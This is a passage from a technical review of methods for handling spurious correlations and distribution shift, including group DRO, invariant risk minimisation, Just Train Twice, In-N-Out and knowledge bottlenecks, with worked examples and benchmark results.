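| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | In the balanced set |

Researchers also usually use group labels to choose settings, such as when to stop training. Methods that try to avoid using group labels have to guess which examples conflict with the shortcut.

The labels for the spurious feature do not have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA hair-colour test with lipstick as a stand-in for gender, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for ordinary training.

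The rare examples have to be representative. Jo and colleagues changed CelebA so that all the blond men in the training data had no glasses and all those in the test data wore them. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8% for group DRO and from 80.7% to 50.3% for last-layer retraining. Jo and colleagues' own method extends group DRO by training on small changes to the network's internal features that are chosen to make classification harder, with larger changes for smaller groups. Its accuracy fell less, from 90.4% to 72.1%. Blond men with glasses may be harder to classify, which would account for part of each drop. But giving more weight to the 1,387 blond men in the original training set cannot teach a network about kinds of blond men who are not among them.

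## What can be done when the spurious feature is unknown?

Developers who don't know which feature is spurious may still know where each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a training method based on this knowledge. If 80% of cows in one country's photos stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but unstable across them. Pooling and shuffling the photos removes the information needed to detect that instability.

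### Invariant risk minimisation

One of their examples has a target y, a cause of it, x₁, and an effect of it, x₂:

y = x₁ + noise,

x₂ = y + noise.

Both x₁ and the noise in y have variance σ², which differs between environments. The noise in x₂ always has variance 1. The best linear rule for predicting y depends on the environment unless it uses only x₁.

| Inputs used | Best rule when σ² = 10 | Best rule when σ² = 20 |
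|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.00x₁ | 1.00x₁ |
| x₂ | 0.95x₂ | 0.98x₂ |
| Both | 0.09x₁ + 0.91x₂ | 0.05x₁ + 0.95x₂ |

Using both inputs gives the lowest training error, but that rule can be wrong by any amount if something changes x₂ later.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It minimises

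Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ),

where R_e is the average loss in environment e, on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every training environment. In other words, refitting the classifier to any one environment would not improve it there.

That condition is hard to enforce because checking it means solving another training problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier as multiplication by w = 1 and minimises

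Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ(dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative measures whether scaling all the model's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in that environment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that labels are −1 or 1, that a picture's colour matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, and that its shape matches 75% of the time in both. The loss is half the squared error. The best colour-only rule for the pooled data outputs 0.7 or −0.7. The best size is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to a multiplier on the output, taken at 1, are −0.07 and 0.07. A rule that outputs 0.5 or −0.5 according to shape has a derivative of zero in both. The colour rule has a lower total loss (0.51 against 0.75), but its penalty is λ times the sum of the squared derivatives, or 0.0098λ, so the shape rule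 has the lower IRMv1 objective once λ exceeds about 24.

### The Colored MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, the task described earlier of sorting coloured digits into low and high. The training environments have the same proportions as the example above, but colour matches the label only 10% of the time in the test environment.

| Model | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
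|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by 17 points and raised accuracy in the test environment by 50, without any information identifying colour as the spurious feature. The model trained on grey images was more accurate than IRM in both training and testing, so removing a known spurious feature worked better here than inferring it.

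IRM can reject a feature only if its relation to the label differs between the training environments. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested the original code on other coloured versions of the digits, with two ways of dividing the data into environments, and IRM never did better than ERM. Training on grey images worked perfectly in these tests too.

### How many environments does it need?

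Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, but the guarantees require many more. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a representation that is invariant in the training environments is invariant everywhere if there are more than

d − r + d/r

sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and r = 50, that means more than 52 environments. They call the requirement pessimistic and note that two environments are often enough in their experiments.

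In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show that, for a linear model with unlimited data, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the best predictor that uses only the core features if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, IRM relies on spurious features, and there is a predictor using only spurious features that has a lower training loss than the best core-only predictor.

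Several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose two spurious features average 1 and 2 for positive examples in one environment, and 2 and 1 in another, with the signs reversed for negative examples and the same random spread in both environments. Their sum averages 3 for positive examples in both, so it looks like a core feature. If both features change sign after deployment, that average becomes −3. A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would expose the problem, because no weighted combination of the two features has the same average in all three unless both weights are zero.

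For nonlinear models, adding training environments helps only if they come close to covering the conditions of use. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost exactly like the ideal one on training data, but behaves like ERM in a sufficiently different environment. If the spurious correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. A flexible network can use core features for inputs like those in training and spurious features for all others, and the penalty does not prevent this because it is computed only on training inputs. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training usually finds it. The same objections apply to several related methods, such as penalising differences in loss between environments.

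### What the practical penalty misses

IRMv1 can also fail where the original condition would succeed. Kamath and colleagues show this in the earlier case where shape is the stronger cue, wrong 10% of the time compared with 20% or 25% for colour. After the colours reverse, a model that exactly meets IRMv1's condition has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for a model that uses only shape.

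This happens because the penalty checks only the overall scale of the outputs. When shape and colour agree, the ideal output has a size of 0.95 in one environment and 0.93 in the other. When they disagree, it is 0.38 or 0.50, in the direction that shape indicates. The model uses 0.96 when they agree, which is too confident, and 0.29 when they disagree, which is too cautious. The two errors cancel out in the derivative. As with ERM here, this affects the model's confidence but not its yes-or-no answers. However, Kamath and colleagues prove that the problem can persist even with infinitely many training environments.

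### Carefully tuned ERM as a rival

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight specialised methods, including IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks and tried the same number of hyperparameter settings for each method. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any of the three ways they used to choose hyperparameters. When they chose them using validation data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%.

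"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" suggests that its empirical risk minimization (ERM) baseline did so well partly because the study used a larger network, altered the training images more heavily and tuned more carefully than most earlier studies. In six of its seven datasets, the environments are things like photographs and sketches of the same objects, and they probably carry little information about how images relate to labels. Matching ERM on those six is therefore weak evidence of how well a method resists a shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses.

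Colored MNIST is the exception. The table shows average accuracy when each of its three environments takes a turn as the test.

| How the researchers chose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one training environment at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Validation data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers used labelled data from the test environment, which real developers would not have. Validation data from the training environments favour the colour rule for the same reason that training does. Validating on a left-out environment would leave only one for training here, since another is reserved for testing, so IRM would have nothing to compare it with.

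Later methods have sometimes done better on this test. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) compares 15 methods with the colours reversed. ERM scores 21.1%, IRM 21.5% and the best of the other existing methods 27.6%, while the paper's own method reaches 59.9%. That is still well below the 75% achievable using shape, and scores on this dataset depend heavily on how researchers choose the settings.

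*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that specialised methods disappoint because their penalties raise the training error, which can hurt accuracy in both old and new environments. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models that already minimise the training error. This seems sensible when the core features predict the label perfectly. In Colored MNIST, however, ignoring colour raises the training error, so strictly enforcing the constraint would rule out a model that classifies by shape.

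### Why pooled data cannot identify the stable feature

Many datasets do not record which environment each example came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that learning stable features from such data is "fundamentally impossible" without further assumptions or information.

Suppose two features, A and B, each match the label 90% of the time, independently given the label. In one possible world, A is the core feature, and B will match the label only 10% of the time after a shift. In another, A and B swap roles. The training data are the same in both worlds, so any training method produces the same rule in both.

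| Rule | Accuracy in training | After B reverses | After A reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Follow B | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Guess when A and B disagree | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Every rule averages exactly 50% accuracy over the two shifts. After either shift, the features agree in 18% of cases, and in those cases they are equally likely to be both right or both wrong. In the other 82%, any gain a rule makes in one world is matched by an equal loss in the other. More data of the same kind cannot help, because even an infinite dataset would be the same in both worlds.

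Environment labels can reveal which of two equally predictive features is unstable. If the data consist of two equal halves, and B matches the label 95% of the time in one half and 85% in the other while A stays at 90%, then B is the unstable feature. Without environment labels, a program cannot safely choose the halves itself, because the same pooled data could also be divided so that A varies and B stays at 90%. Lin and colleagues therefore use additional information about the examples to infer the environments, and derive conditions under which this identifies the stable features.

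Sometimes identifying the spurious feature requires knowing what the developer wants the model to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the background would be the relevant feature if someone wanted to classify birds by habitat, even with the same pictures and labels.

### Treating early mistakes as minority examples

One possible assumption is that networks learn the shortcut first, as simplicity bias often leads them to do. Early mistakes are then likely to be examples that conflict with the shortcut. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use this in a simple procedure:

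1. Train an ordinary network for a limited time.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network on all the data, with each of those examples repeated many times.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO, which uses group labels in training. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. The mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the mistakes but only 1.2% of the training data. Replacing each mistake with a random example from the same group hardly changed the result (86.0%), so the method seems to work by roughly rebalancing the groups.

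The best rule for the second training run depends on how many times that run counts each of the first model's mistakes. In the earlier two-cue example, the auxiliary cue is right 90% of the time and the core cue 75%, so the first model follows the auxiliary cue and gets 10% of the examples wrong. If the second run counts each mistake fewer than 3 times, the best rule still follows the auxiliary cue. If it counts each mistake between 3 and 27 times, the best rule follows the core cue. Above 27, the best rule predicts the opposite of what the auxiliary cue indicates, because examples where that cue is wrong dominate the data.

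The same procedure would do harm if the core cue were the one that is right 90% of the time. The first model would rely on the core cue, and counting each of its mistakes between 3 and 27 times would make the second model rely on the spurious cue.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time. The first has a loss that gives more influence to examples it already finds easy, which strengthens its early preferences. For each example, the second network's loss has the weight

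L₁/(L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' current losses on that example. If L₂ is 0.5, an example that the first network finds easy (L₁ = 0.05) has a weight of 0.09, and one that it finds hard (L₁ = 3) has a weight of 0.86.

They tested this on a different coloured version of the digits, in which the network has to recognise all ten. When 99.5% of the training digits had their usual colour, accuracy on test images with no link between colour and digit rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%.

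Another of their experiments shows when the assumption holds: the misleading feature did harm only when it was easier to learn than the intended one. With 99% of the training digits in their usual colour, networks trained to recognise the digit were 50.3% accurate on test images in which colour and digit were unlinked. Networks trained on the same kind of data to recognise the colour were 99.97% accurate, although the digit predicted the colour as well as the colour predicted the digit.

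### A small network as a shortcut detector

A full-sized network may also learn the core features quickly, and then its mistakes are less useful for finding the shortcut. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, therefore use a network too small to learn anything complicated. They assume that a simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut. The small network has one layer of four image filters followed by a classification layer. After training it, they train a large network, weighting each example by 1 minus the probability that the small network assigned to the correct label.

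One test of this used pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, with a short coloured line that indicated the class added to 30% of the training images. Given only the weights from a small network, a simple classifier could tell whether an image had the line 91.5% of the time. With weights from a full-sized network, it was right 70.0% of the time, which is no better than always answering "no line". Using the small network's weights made the large network more accurate when the lines pointed to the wrong class, and slightly less accurate when they pointed to the right one.

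High accuracy from a small network can also be an early warning sign of a shortcut. On another coloured set of digits, a small network came within three points of a large network's 99.9% accuracy, and the large network scored only 38.4% on ordinary digits. But a small network will also do well if the task is easy, and the method would then reduce the weight of good examples.

### Training models to disagree

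Instead of guessing which feature is spurious, developers can train several models that use different features and choose between them later. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a network with two or more output layers, each of which has to predict the training labels.
2. At the same time, train those layers to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled examples from the new setting.
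3. Label a few of the examples on which the answers differ most, and keep the output layer that gets the most right.

One study removed every image of a bird on an unusual background from the Waterbirds training data, so that bird and background predicted the label equally well. Using 16 labelled examples from the new setting, its method reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of independently trained networks.

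This is consistent with the impossibility argument, because the new examples supply the missing information. In the example with features A and B, the core feature is right in 99% of the cases where the two disagree after the shift, so a single label from such a case would almost certainly identify it. The unlabelled examples alone would show that the features can disagree, but not which one to follow. The method also needs unlabelled examples in which the features disagree, so a new collection in which every waterbird was still on water would not help.

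Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after another. The second has to fit the training data and also disagree with the first on unlabelled examples from outside the training distribution. With two possible labels, the penalty for agreement is

−log(p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to the same label. It is 1.71 if both are 0.9, and 0.20 if one is 0.9 and the other 0.1. Lee and colleagues aim for independent answers because a model could disagree completely by reversing its answers on the new examples while still using the same feature.

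### The need for group labels in validation

Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure do not need group labels for training, but for the results above, researchers used those labels to choose settings, such as how long to train the first network. The table shows worst-group accuracy when researchers chose the settings by worst-group or average accuracy on validation data.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
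|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

When training settings were chosen without group labels, the first two methods lost 24 to 53 points and scored below ordinary training (72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA), although the settings for ordinary training were chosen by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. Lee and colleagues' method depended much less on group labels for this choice, but it used labelled examples from the new environment to select an output layer. On CelebA, it also scored far below the other two methods when they had group labels.

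Just Train Twice can work with few group labels. It reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation examples, but only 76.0% with half as many. In Delzer and Bender's 2026 experiments, validation on tiny groups gave overoptimistic scores, so using so few examples calls for caution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to know about the spurious correlation to define the groups. Their method therefore reduces the labeling needed to handle a known spurious feature, but does not solve the problem of an unknown one.

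Balancing the classes is a simpler alternative that needs no knowledge of the spurious feature. Liu and colleagues note that it does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments. Group DRO scored 69.9% there, Just Train Twice 69.3%, and ordinary training 57.4%. Gourabathina and colleagues' 2026 results on the same dataset also suggested that class balancing provides much of the gain. A method that claims to find unknown shortcuts should therefore have to beat class balancing as well as ordinary training.

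## How can auxiliary knowledge be supplied so that it helps after a shift?

Developers can train a model to predict an auxiliary variable from the other inputs instead of giving it the variable as an input. The model can learn this task before it learns to predict the label or at the same time. If both predictions need the same features, learning one helps with the other. Because the model does not need the variable's value after training, later changes in the variable itself cannot mislead it.

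Caruana and de Sa, in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, showed in the 1990s that some variables work better as outputs than as inputs. They gave a small neural network two numbers, A and B, in binary code, and trained it on 50 examples to compute a smooth function of A + B. An extra variable was the same function of A − B, which has almost no correlation with the target. Adding it as an input barely changed the error (0.0647, against 0.0648 without it). Using it as an extra output lowered the error to 0.0631, because the network has to decode A and B to compute either function.

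In another test, the extra variables were A and B, unencoded but with random noise added. They worked better as inputs when there was little noise, since the network could skip the decoding, and better as outputs when there was more. At some noise levels, using them as inputs was worse than leaving them out. Some of the noise in an input carries through to the network's answer, but when the network learns to predict the noisy variable instead, much of the noise averages out during training.

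The test examples here came from the same distribution as the training examples. The idea also explained an earlier result on pneumonia patients. Doctors would not have certain lab results for future patients, and using those results as extra outputs helped more than using noisy predictions of them as inputs. Caruana and de Sa (2003), in *Benefitting from the Variables that Variable Selection Discards*, later took variables that a selection procedure had rejected and used them as extra outputs, which somewhat improved predictions on pneumonia and DNA data.

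### Why predicting the variable is safer than reading it

Xie and colleagues extended the idea to distribution shift. In their linear model, described earlier, a short summary w of the input x affects both the label y and the auxiliary variable z, and so do hidden influences u. Their aux-outputs model learns in two steps:

1. Learn to predict z from x on unlabelled examples, from both the training distribution and the new one. The prediction has to pass through a narrow layer of k numbers, where k is the number of components in w.
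2. Learn to predict y from those k numbers, using the labelled examples.

Theorem 1 compares this with a baseline that predicts y directly from x:

E[R_ood(aux-outputs)] ≤ E[R_ood(baseline)],

where R_ood is the average squared error on the new distribution and E averages over possible training sets. The inequality holds for every new distribution of x and u that the assumptions below allow, however extreme.

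The theorem holds because the narrow layer removes directions in which the baseline can make mistakes. Suppose x has two independent components, each with variance 1, and y and z depend on x only through x₁. The noise in y has variance 1, and there are 100 labelled examples. The baseline has to estimate a coefficient for x₂ and is typically off by 0.1. If the variance of x₂ rises to 400, the baseline's extra error is about 4.01. The aux-outputs model has learned from the unlabelled data that x₂ is irrelevant, so its extra error stays at about 0.01. If the variance of x₁ rises to 400 instead, both models have an extra error of about 4. The theorem therefore guarantees that the aux-outputs model is no worse than the baseline on average, but not that it is accurate.

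The proof needs several assumptions:

- All the relations are linear and stay the same after the shift. Only the distributions of x and u change.
- The hidden influences u are independent of x and average zero in both settings.
- The auxiliary variable has at least as many components as w and as u, and it reflects every component of w.
- Developers have unlimited unlabelled pairs of x and z from both distributions, and at least as many labelled examples as x and u have components.

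The condition that z reflects all of w is easy to violate. If y depends on x₁ and x₂ but z depends only on x₁, a layer trained to predict z may discard x₂, and the model may do worse than the baseline even without a shift. The theorem also does not compare the model with one that reads z, which may be better when z is reliable in both settings.

### The In-N-Out algorithm

The aux-outputs model gives up whatever z reveals about u. In-N-Out recovers some of the benefit by using a model that reads z as a teacher:

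1. Train an aux-inputs model, which reads x and z, on the labelled examples.
2. Train a separate network to predict z from x on all the unlabelled examples, including those from the new setting.
3. Use the aux-inputs model to label the unlabelled examples from the training distribution.
4. Train the network from step 2 to predict y from x, using both the true labels and the labels from step 3.

The aux-inputs model labels only examples from the training distribution, where z is reliable, and the final network does not take z as an input. Robust self-training uses a similar teacher but lacks the second step. Xie and colleagues also tried an extra round, in which the final network labels all the unlabelled examples, including those from the new setting, and then trains on them.

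Theorem 2 shows when the teacher helps. For a model whose only input is x, the effect of u on the labels is noise. If u contributes a variance of 1 and the true noise has a variance of 0.01, the total noise variance for that model is 1.01. For the teacher it is only 0.01, because u can be determined from x and z. Since estimation error is proportional to noise, the teacher's labels are much more accurate than the originals.

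Excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible rule based on x. By the theorem, In-N-Out's excess error after the shift is, with high probability, at most σ²/(a − bσ²) times that of the aux-outputs model, where σ² is the true noise variance and a and b are positive constants for the problem. This factor falls to zero as the noise disappears. The theorem requires that u affect y in training and that σ² be small enough to keep a − bσ² positive. It applies to a slightly simplified version of the algorithm, whose final step uses only the teacher's labels.

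### Results on satellite data and photographs

Xie and colleagues tested both methods on the tasks where they had tried aux-inputs.

| Model | Cropland, ID | Cropland, OOD | Land cover, ID | Land cover, OOD | CelebA, ID | CelebA, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aux-outputs | 95.1% | 91.6% | 72.5% | 61.0% | 94.0% | 77.7% |
| In-N-Out without step 2 | 94.9% | 91.2% | 76.5% | 59.2% | 93.8% | 78.5% |
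| In-N-Out | 95.5% | 91.9% | 77.4% | 61.5% | 93.4% | 79.4% |
| In-N-Out with the extra round | 95.5% | 92.2% | 77.1% | 62.6% | 93.8% | 80.4% |

The aux-outputs model beat the baseline out of distribution on all three tasks, by 1.3 points on cropland, 2.7 on land cover and 5.0 on CelebA. On cropland, the coordinates and vegetation bands lowered OOD accuracy when used as inputs but raised it when used as outputs. On land cover, the 90% intervals of the baseline and the aux-outputs model overlap slightly, but In-N-Out with the extra round is clearly above the baseline.

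On land cover, in-distribution accuracy fell 3.4 points below the baseline, although neither model reads the climate data. The linear theory does not predict this drop. Perhaps the features that best predict climate leave out details that distinguish types of land. In-N-Out more than made up the loss. With 16,000 labelled examples it reached 77.4%, while a model trained on 160,000 reached 80.5%.

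Xie and colleagues tested whether the unlabelled examples have to come from the new setting by repeating the first aux-outputs step on land cover with equal amounts of data from different places. Keeping the amounts equal left a quarter as much unlabelled data as before.

| Unlabelled examples from | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside Africa only | 69.7% ± 0.5 | 57.7% ± 1.6 |
| Africa only | 69.9% ± 0.4 | 59.3% ± 1.0 |
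| Both | 70.1% ± 0.5 | 59.8% ± 1.0 |

Without African examples, the model did no better in Africa than the baseline, which scored 58.3%. The intervals overlap, so the evidence is only suggestive. On cropland, the source of the unlabelled data made no significant difference, perhaps because the shift there is much smaller.

*Physics-Aware Auxiliary Losses Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization of a GNN Synthesizability Filter* (2026) applies the same approach to chemistry. It trains a network to judge whether a molecule is practical to make and also to predict the molecule's complexity and internal strain. The paper reports a gain after a shift, but in distribution the AUC was between 0.995 and 0.997 with or without the extra outputs. Testing only on familiar molecules would therefore not have shown the benefit.

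### Priming a network with a rough answer

Developers may have no auxiliary variable but still know which part of the input usually matters. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) uses this knowledge to give a network a better shortcut. A priming module makes a rough prediction from the important part alone, such as the main object in a photo. The main network receives this prediction together with the whole input. The module and the main network learn from the same labels.

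The rough prediction contains no new information, since the module computes it from the input. It can still change what the network learns, because networks tend to learn simple functions of their inputs first. Wen and colleagues show this with 1,000 examples of y = 1.5x⁵ + 2x plus noise, for x between 0 and 1. In that range, 1.5x⁴ + 2x fits almost as well. They gave a network x and one extra input, then tested it on values of x between 1 and 2.

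| Extra input | Error, x from 0 to 1 | Error, x from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always 0) | 0.10 | 18.13 |
| x⁴ | 0.10 | 9.06 |
| x⁵ | 0.10 | 0.24 |

All three networks fitted the familiar range equally well. The network given x⁴ learned the wrong function, and its predictions in the new range stayed within about 0.26 of 1.5x⁴ + 2x. The hint therefore determines how the network extrapolates, whether or not the hint is right.

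On photos of animals in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings, priming a network with a crop of the main object raised OOD accuracy from 42.6% to 49.0% and ID accuracy from 66.1% to 71.1%. A network that saw only the crop scored 47.5% OOD and 62.8% ID, so the rest of the photo was still useful.

The contrast was larger in simulated driving, where networks that see past frames tend to copy the previous action. Wen and colleagues made the rough prediction from the latest frame alone.

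| Model | Routes completed | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| All recent frames | 34.1% ± 7.5 | 36.1 ± 14.5 |
| Latest frame only | 13.1% ± 1.8 | 11.1 ± 2.9 |
| All recent frames, with priming | 49.3% ± 3.6 | 12.0 ± 1.9 |

The car that used all the frames often stopped at a light and never moved again. The car that used only the latest frame could not estimate its speed and tended to crash. With priming, the car kept the information about speed and mostly avoided getting stuck. Priming needed no expert to answer questions and no trial runs, unlike the interventions against causal confusion described earlier.

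Choosing the right part of the input matters more than adding the extra module. When both parts of the network received all the frames, only 37.1% of routes succeeded. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice can make performance worse.

### A bottleneck of medical knowledge

Priming leaves a network free to use the whole input. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, instead force a model to base its diagnosis on signs that doctors use. They build it in three stages:

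1. A language model reads passages from medical articles and writes 150 yes-or-no questions about a scan, such as whether a lung has collapsed.
2. For each question, another language model finds the answer in the written reports that accompany a large collection of scans. A simple classifier then learns to answer the question from the image.
3. A linear layer turns the 150 answers into a diagnosis. During training, a penalty pushes each weight towards the sign that a language model expects from medical knowledge.

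The tests were deliberately extreme. In one, all the positive X-rays in training came from one source (the NIH or Stanford) and all the negative ones came from the other, and the test data reversed the pairing. Another did the same with skin images from Barcelona and Vienna. The training labels alone cannot show whether a model should detect the disease or the hospital, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

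| Model | X-rays, ID | X-rays, OOD | Skin images, ID | Skin images, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned network | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 10.0% |
| Network trained on the same signs, without a bottleneck | 95.0% | 31.8% | 99.6% | 27.9% |
| Bottleneck plus an unrestricted predictor | 99.6% | 8.2% | 100.0% | 26.8% |
| Knowledge bottleneck | 91.6% | 52.3% | 88.2% | 77.5% |

The ordinary network had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly. Training it on the medical signs helped, much as aux-outputs would, but the network could still use its other features. Adding an unrestricted predictor to the bottleneck brought most of the shortcut back, so correct knowledge protected the model only when the model could not easily bypass it.

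On X-rays, the bottleneck raised accuracy by 52 points and stopped the model from being systematically wrong, but the model was still of little use in that test. Guessing would have scored 50%, because the test had equal numbers of positive and negative scans. The model with the bottleneck did much better on the skin images. Across five shifts for each image type, including shifts in sex and age, average OOD accuracy rose from 17.0% to 58.8% on X-rays and from 47.6% to 70.5% on skin images.

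The restriction can lower accuracy when there is no shortcut to avoid. On ordinary skin datasets, the bottleneck scored 78.1% and the fine-tuned network 84.3%. On ordinary X-rays, the bottleneck scored 73.1%, above the fine-tuned network (70.2%) and slightly below a linear classifier that used a pretrained network's features (73.8%). Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker skin results to a lack of good data for training the 150 classifiers. No existing collection pairs skin images with reports, so a language model generated the captions.

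The medical articles contributed little. When the language model wrote its questions without reading any, the overall score, which averages performance with and without the artificial shortcuts, fell only from 73.7% to 72.9% on X-rays and from 78.2% to 77.7% on skin images. Replacing the trained classifiers with an image-text model's similarity scores lowered the score more, to 69.9% and 73.4%. As with the reasoning shortcuts described earlier, knowing which signs matter is not enough if the model cannot recognise them.

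### Coefficients from a language model

For data in tables, a language model can estimate how strongly each variable should affect the outcome. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, build these estimates into regression. Ordinary ridge regression pulls every coefficient towards zero to limit the effect of noise. Their method pulls the coefficients β towards the language model's estimates μ by minimising

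L(β) + ½λ(β − μ)ᵀP(β − μ),

where L(β) measures how badly the model fits the data, λ sets the overall strength of the pull, and P sets its relative strength for different coefficients. They asked the language model for 50 sets of coefficients and averaged them to get μ. In some versions, P pulled harder on coefficients that varied little between the 50 sets.

With one standardised variable and a noise variance of 1, the result is a weighted average,

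(nb + λμ)/(n + λ),

where b is the coefficient that fits the n training examples best. Suppose b is 0.2, μ is 0.6 and λ is 100. With 300 examples the coefficient becomes 0.3, while ridge regression, where μ is 0, would give 0.15. With 27,000 examples it stays at about 0.2, so the prior has almost no effect unless λ grows too.

Langseth and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. The table shows how much it improved on ordinary shrinkage for one split of the training data. The gain is the reduction in squared error for house prices and cancer deaths, and the increase in AUC for heart disease and diabetes.

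| Task | Training examples | Shift | ID gain | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 284 | Newer to older housing | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Cancer deaths by county | 1,106 | Southern US to other regions | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Heart disease | 242 | Cleveland to Hungary and Switzerland | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Diabetes | 316 | Age 29 or under to over 29 | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Income | 27,124 | Private to other employment | None | None |

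Predictions after the shift improved on four of the five datasets. On three of those, in-distribution predictions improved at least as much, so the prior mainly helped the model cope with a small sample. Only the cancer data show a gain specific to the shift, which is weak evidence that the effect is general. On that dataset, the model had enough examples to fit data from the South well without the prior, and the prior seems to have corrected relations that did not hold outside the South. The average OOD gain over repeated splits was 2.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 3.0%.

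The content of the estimates mattered. Langseth and colleagues shuffled the estimates among the variables or flipped their signs at random, and the real estimates clearly did better than the altered ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. But some of the knowledge came from the researchers, whose prompts included hints about the expected signs of the main effects. The language models may also have seen these well-known datasets in training.

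Choosing a good prior is also difficult. On house prices, 48 combinations of language model and method ranged from 2.3% worse than ordinary shrinkage to 11.2% better, and cross-validation on the training population chose one that was 2.7% better. Cross-validation can also select a very small λ when a stronger prior would help only after the shift, which is one possible explanation for the income result.

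### Relearning an unstable feature in the new setting

All these methods are meant to stop an unstable relation from misleading the model. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* instead lets the model learn the new relation after the shift, without labels from the new setting.

In the earlier two-cue example, the training data could not show that the model should reverse the auxiliary cue once its accuracy fell to 10%. Unlabelled examples from the new setting can. If the cues err independently, the core cue is right 75% of the time and the auxiliary cue is right with probability q, they agree with probability

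0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q.

If the two cues agree on 30% of the new examples, q must be 0.1. The core cue is wrong a quarter of the time, but the calculation accounts for that error rate, so we can use a weak cue to work out how to use a stronger one.

The general method uses the stable prediction to give each new example a provisional label Ŷ, then learns how the unstable feature U relates to those labels. It corrects for wrong labels with

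P(Y = 1 | U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of true 0s and 1s that have the right provisional label. The method can estimate both shares from the stable model's own probabilities. Finally, it adds the log-odds from the stable and unstable features and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, so as not to count that frequency twice.

On Colored MNIST with reversed colours, this raised accuracy from 70.6% for the stable predictor alone to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a model trained on labelled test data. The source of the provisional labels is crucial. In a simulation similar to the two-cue example, the new method reached 89.2%, while an ordinary model that adapted to its own labels stayed at 9.9% because those labels came from the misleading cue.

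The gains on real images were smaller. Adaptation added two to three points in each style on photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. All the methods performed about equally well after careful tuning on Camelyon17, the tumour images from different hospitals.

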